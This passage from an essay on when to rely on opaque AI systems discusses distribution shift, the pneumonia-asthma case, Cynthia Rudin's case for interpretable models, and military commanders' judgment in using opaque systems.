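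That calculation also holds only if the new cases resemble the test cases. Nautilus describes an electronic circuit that Adrian Thompson of Sussex University produced in 1996 by having software shuffle its components thousands of times. The circuit learned to tell two tones apart almost perfectly. It relied on faint electromagnetic interference between neighbouring parts, and some of the components it needed weren't connected to the rest. When Thompson copied the layout onto other components, or the room temperature changed, the circuit failed. A network that answered questions about pictures had a similar weakness. When asked whether a window had drapes, it looked for a bed, apparently because bedrooms in its training pictures tended to have drapes.

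People fail in unfamiliar conditions too, as the firefighters in the damaged skyscraper might have. But a person sometimes notices that something is wrong, like the officer who ordered his crew out of the burning house before he knew why. A machine may give a confident answer in a situation that resembles nothing in its training data. Testers can reduce this danger by using data from other hospitals, years and equipment. Some understanding of how a system works helps most with changes that nobody has imagined, because testers can't test for them.

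However thoroughly a machine is tested, it isn't answerable for what it does, since it can't lose its licence or apologise. Durán and Jongsma reply that doctors already take responsibility for MRI scanners they couldn't fully explain. That answer is fair if somebody does take responsibility and knows enough about the machine's limits to deserve the blame. A hospital can arrange this without making the network interpretable. A person may also be owed proper consideration of their own case, which is different from an explanation. A lender who relies on a score that is accurate on average may still wrong an applicant by ignoring an unusual fact, like the broken leg in Meehl's example.

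### Pneumonia patients with asthma

A good test score can hide dangerous mistakes, as a medical project in Pittsburgh showed. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were at high risk, so that the hospital could treat low-risk patients at home. They tried several methods, and neural networks were the most accurate. Another method produced rules that people could read, and one of these recommended sending home patients who also had asthma, even though doctors knew that such patients were at especially high risk.

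The pattern in the data was real, because the hospital sent pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care, where they did so well that they seldom developed severe complications. As Rich Caruana and colleagues wrote in 2015, if the rules contained this pattern, "certainly the neural nets had learned it, too", though nobody would have seen it in the nets.

An ordinary test couldn't have caught the problem, because the test patients had received the same care. Suppose, with made-up figures, that 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die if they get intensive care and 25% die if they go home. The program estimates

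P(death | asthma, usual care) = 5%

and the test confirms it. But to decide whom to send home, the hospital needs

P(death | asthma, sent home) = 25%

which the records can't supply, because hardly any of these patients went home.

London argues that the program wasn't biased, because it correctly predicted who would die under existing care. The mistake would have been to use it for a different decision, so he recommends testing systems on exactly the decision they will inform. He is right about the error, but the only direct test would have been to send some patients with asthma home and see whether they died. Having a doctor read the rule was much safer, though it worked only because doctors already knew about asthma. If the rule had been equally misleading about something they had never studied, they might have taken it for a discovery.

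### Whether a readable model would do as well

Cynthia Rudin thinks engineers have to choose between accuracy and readability less often than they suppose. Peters quotes her objection to post hoc explanations of opaque models. If an explanation matched the model completely, we could use it in place of the model, and if it doesn't, it must be wrong about some cases. She therefore wants people to use readable models for high-stakes decisions from the start. She says these models often lose little or no accuracy when the data consist of meaningful features, such as a person's age and previous convictions.

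For such tables of data, the evidence mostly supports her. She and her colleagues found that three short rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests in Florida about as well as COMPAS, a commercial program that courts use. Caruana and colleagues found that a readable model was about as accurate as opaque ones on the pneumonia data. The readable model adds up a separate curve for each factor, plus a few for pairs of factors, so a doctor can see the effect of asthma and correct it. A 2025 study by Sven Kruschel and colleagues compared seven models of this type with seven other common methods on 20 tabular datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability.

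Readable models are sometimes less accurate than opaque ones. Nautilus reported that an IBM researcher offered an insurance company a choice between a neural network and a less accurate set of readable rules. The company chose the rules, although every percentage point of accuracy mattered to it. Opaque methods are also still improving. In 2025, Noah Hollmann and colleagues reported that a network trained in advance on millions of artificial tables beat earlier methods on data sets of up to 10,000 rows. A hospital or bank has to measure for each task how much accuracy it would lose by using a readable model.

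Images are harder, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. The formula that predicted a person's sex from measurable features of the retina seemed to do much worse than the networks. Rudin's group has built networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of its picture with parts of pictures from training, and these come close to the accuracy of ordinary networks. But other researchers have shown that such a network can rate two parts as similar when they don't look alike to a person, so these comparisons may explain less than they seem to. Rudin told Nautilus that in vision, interpretations are "completely within the eye of the beholder".

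No readable model performs nearly as well as a large language model at open-ended writing and conversation. People who want to use a large language model for these tasks have to rely on tests, partial explanations, or limits on what they let it do.

### Judging when to use an opaque system

Somebody still has to decide when to rely on an opaque machine, and that decision may itself be intuitive. Wood and Rebera (2026), writing mainly about the military in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that this can be a strength. They say that, other things being equal, a commander should choose a predictable system or a person over an opaque system unless the opaque one clearly improves matters. When she does use an opaque system, they say, she should know it as a skilled handler knows an animal, from small signs of what it is about to do and when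 it is near its limits.

They also describe judgment as a resource that runs out. A commander may be able to handle the attack she faces but not a second front. If no subordinate or simpler system can take over some of the work, she may do better to let an opaque system intercept incoming missiles than to make every decision herself while exhausted. She can limit where, when and against what it acts. The less she knows about the system, the tighter those limits should be, and she shouldn't use it if she doesn't understand it well enough to set them.

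This is sensible advice about workload, but Wood and Rebera's case for leaving so much to intuition is less convincing. They say that people notice things that matter, such as that an enemy soldier is bathing and it might be wrong to shoot him. They also say that no one can write this sensitivity down as rules, because otherwise engineers would probably have put it into machines already. But neural networks learn a great deal that no one has written down as rules, and we would need experiments to find out whether they can learn this sensitivity too.

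A commander's feel for a machine also has to meet the same conditions as any other intuition. An animal handler works with the same dog every day and soon finds out when she has misread it. But a commander may rarely learn whether a target was correctly identified, and an update may change the system's behaviour just as she is getting used to it. She is also a poor judge of her own exhaustion, for the same reason that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. Wood and Rebera recognise part of this problem. They list people's tendency to trust machines too much among the limits on deployment, and they want fixed rules to make a commander think again when her instincts conflict with those rules. Realistic exercises could supply some of the missing feedback, provided that the system fails in some of them and the commander learns afterwards when it did.
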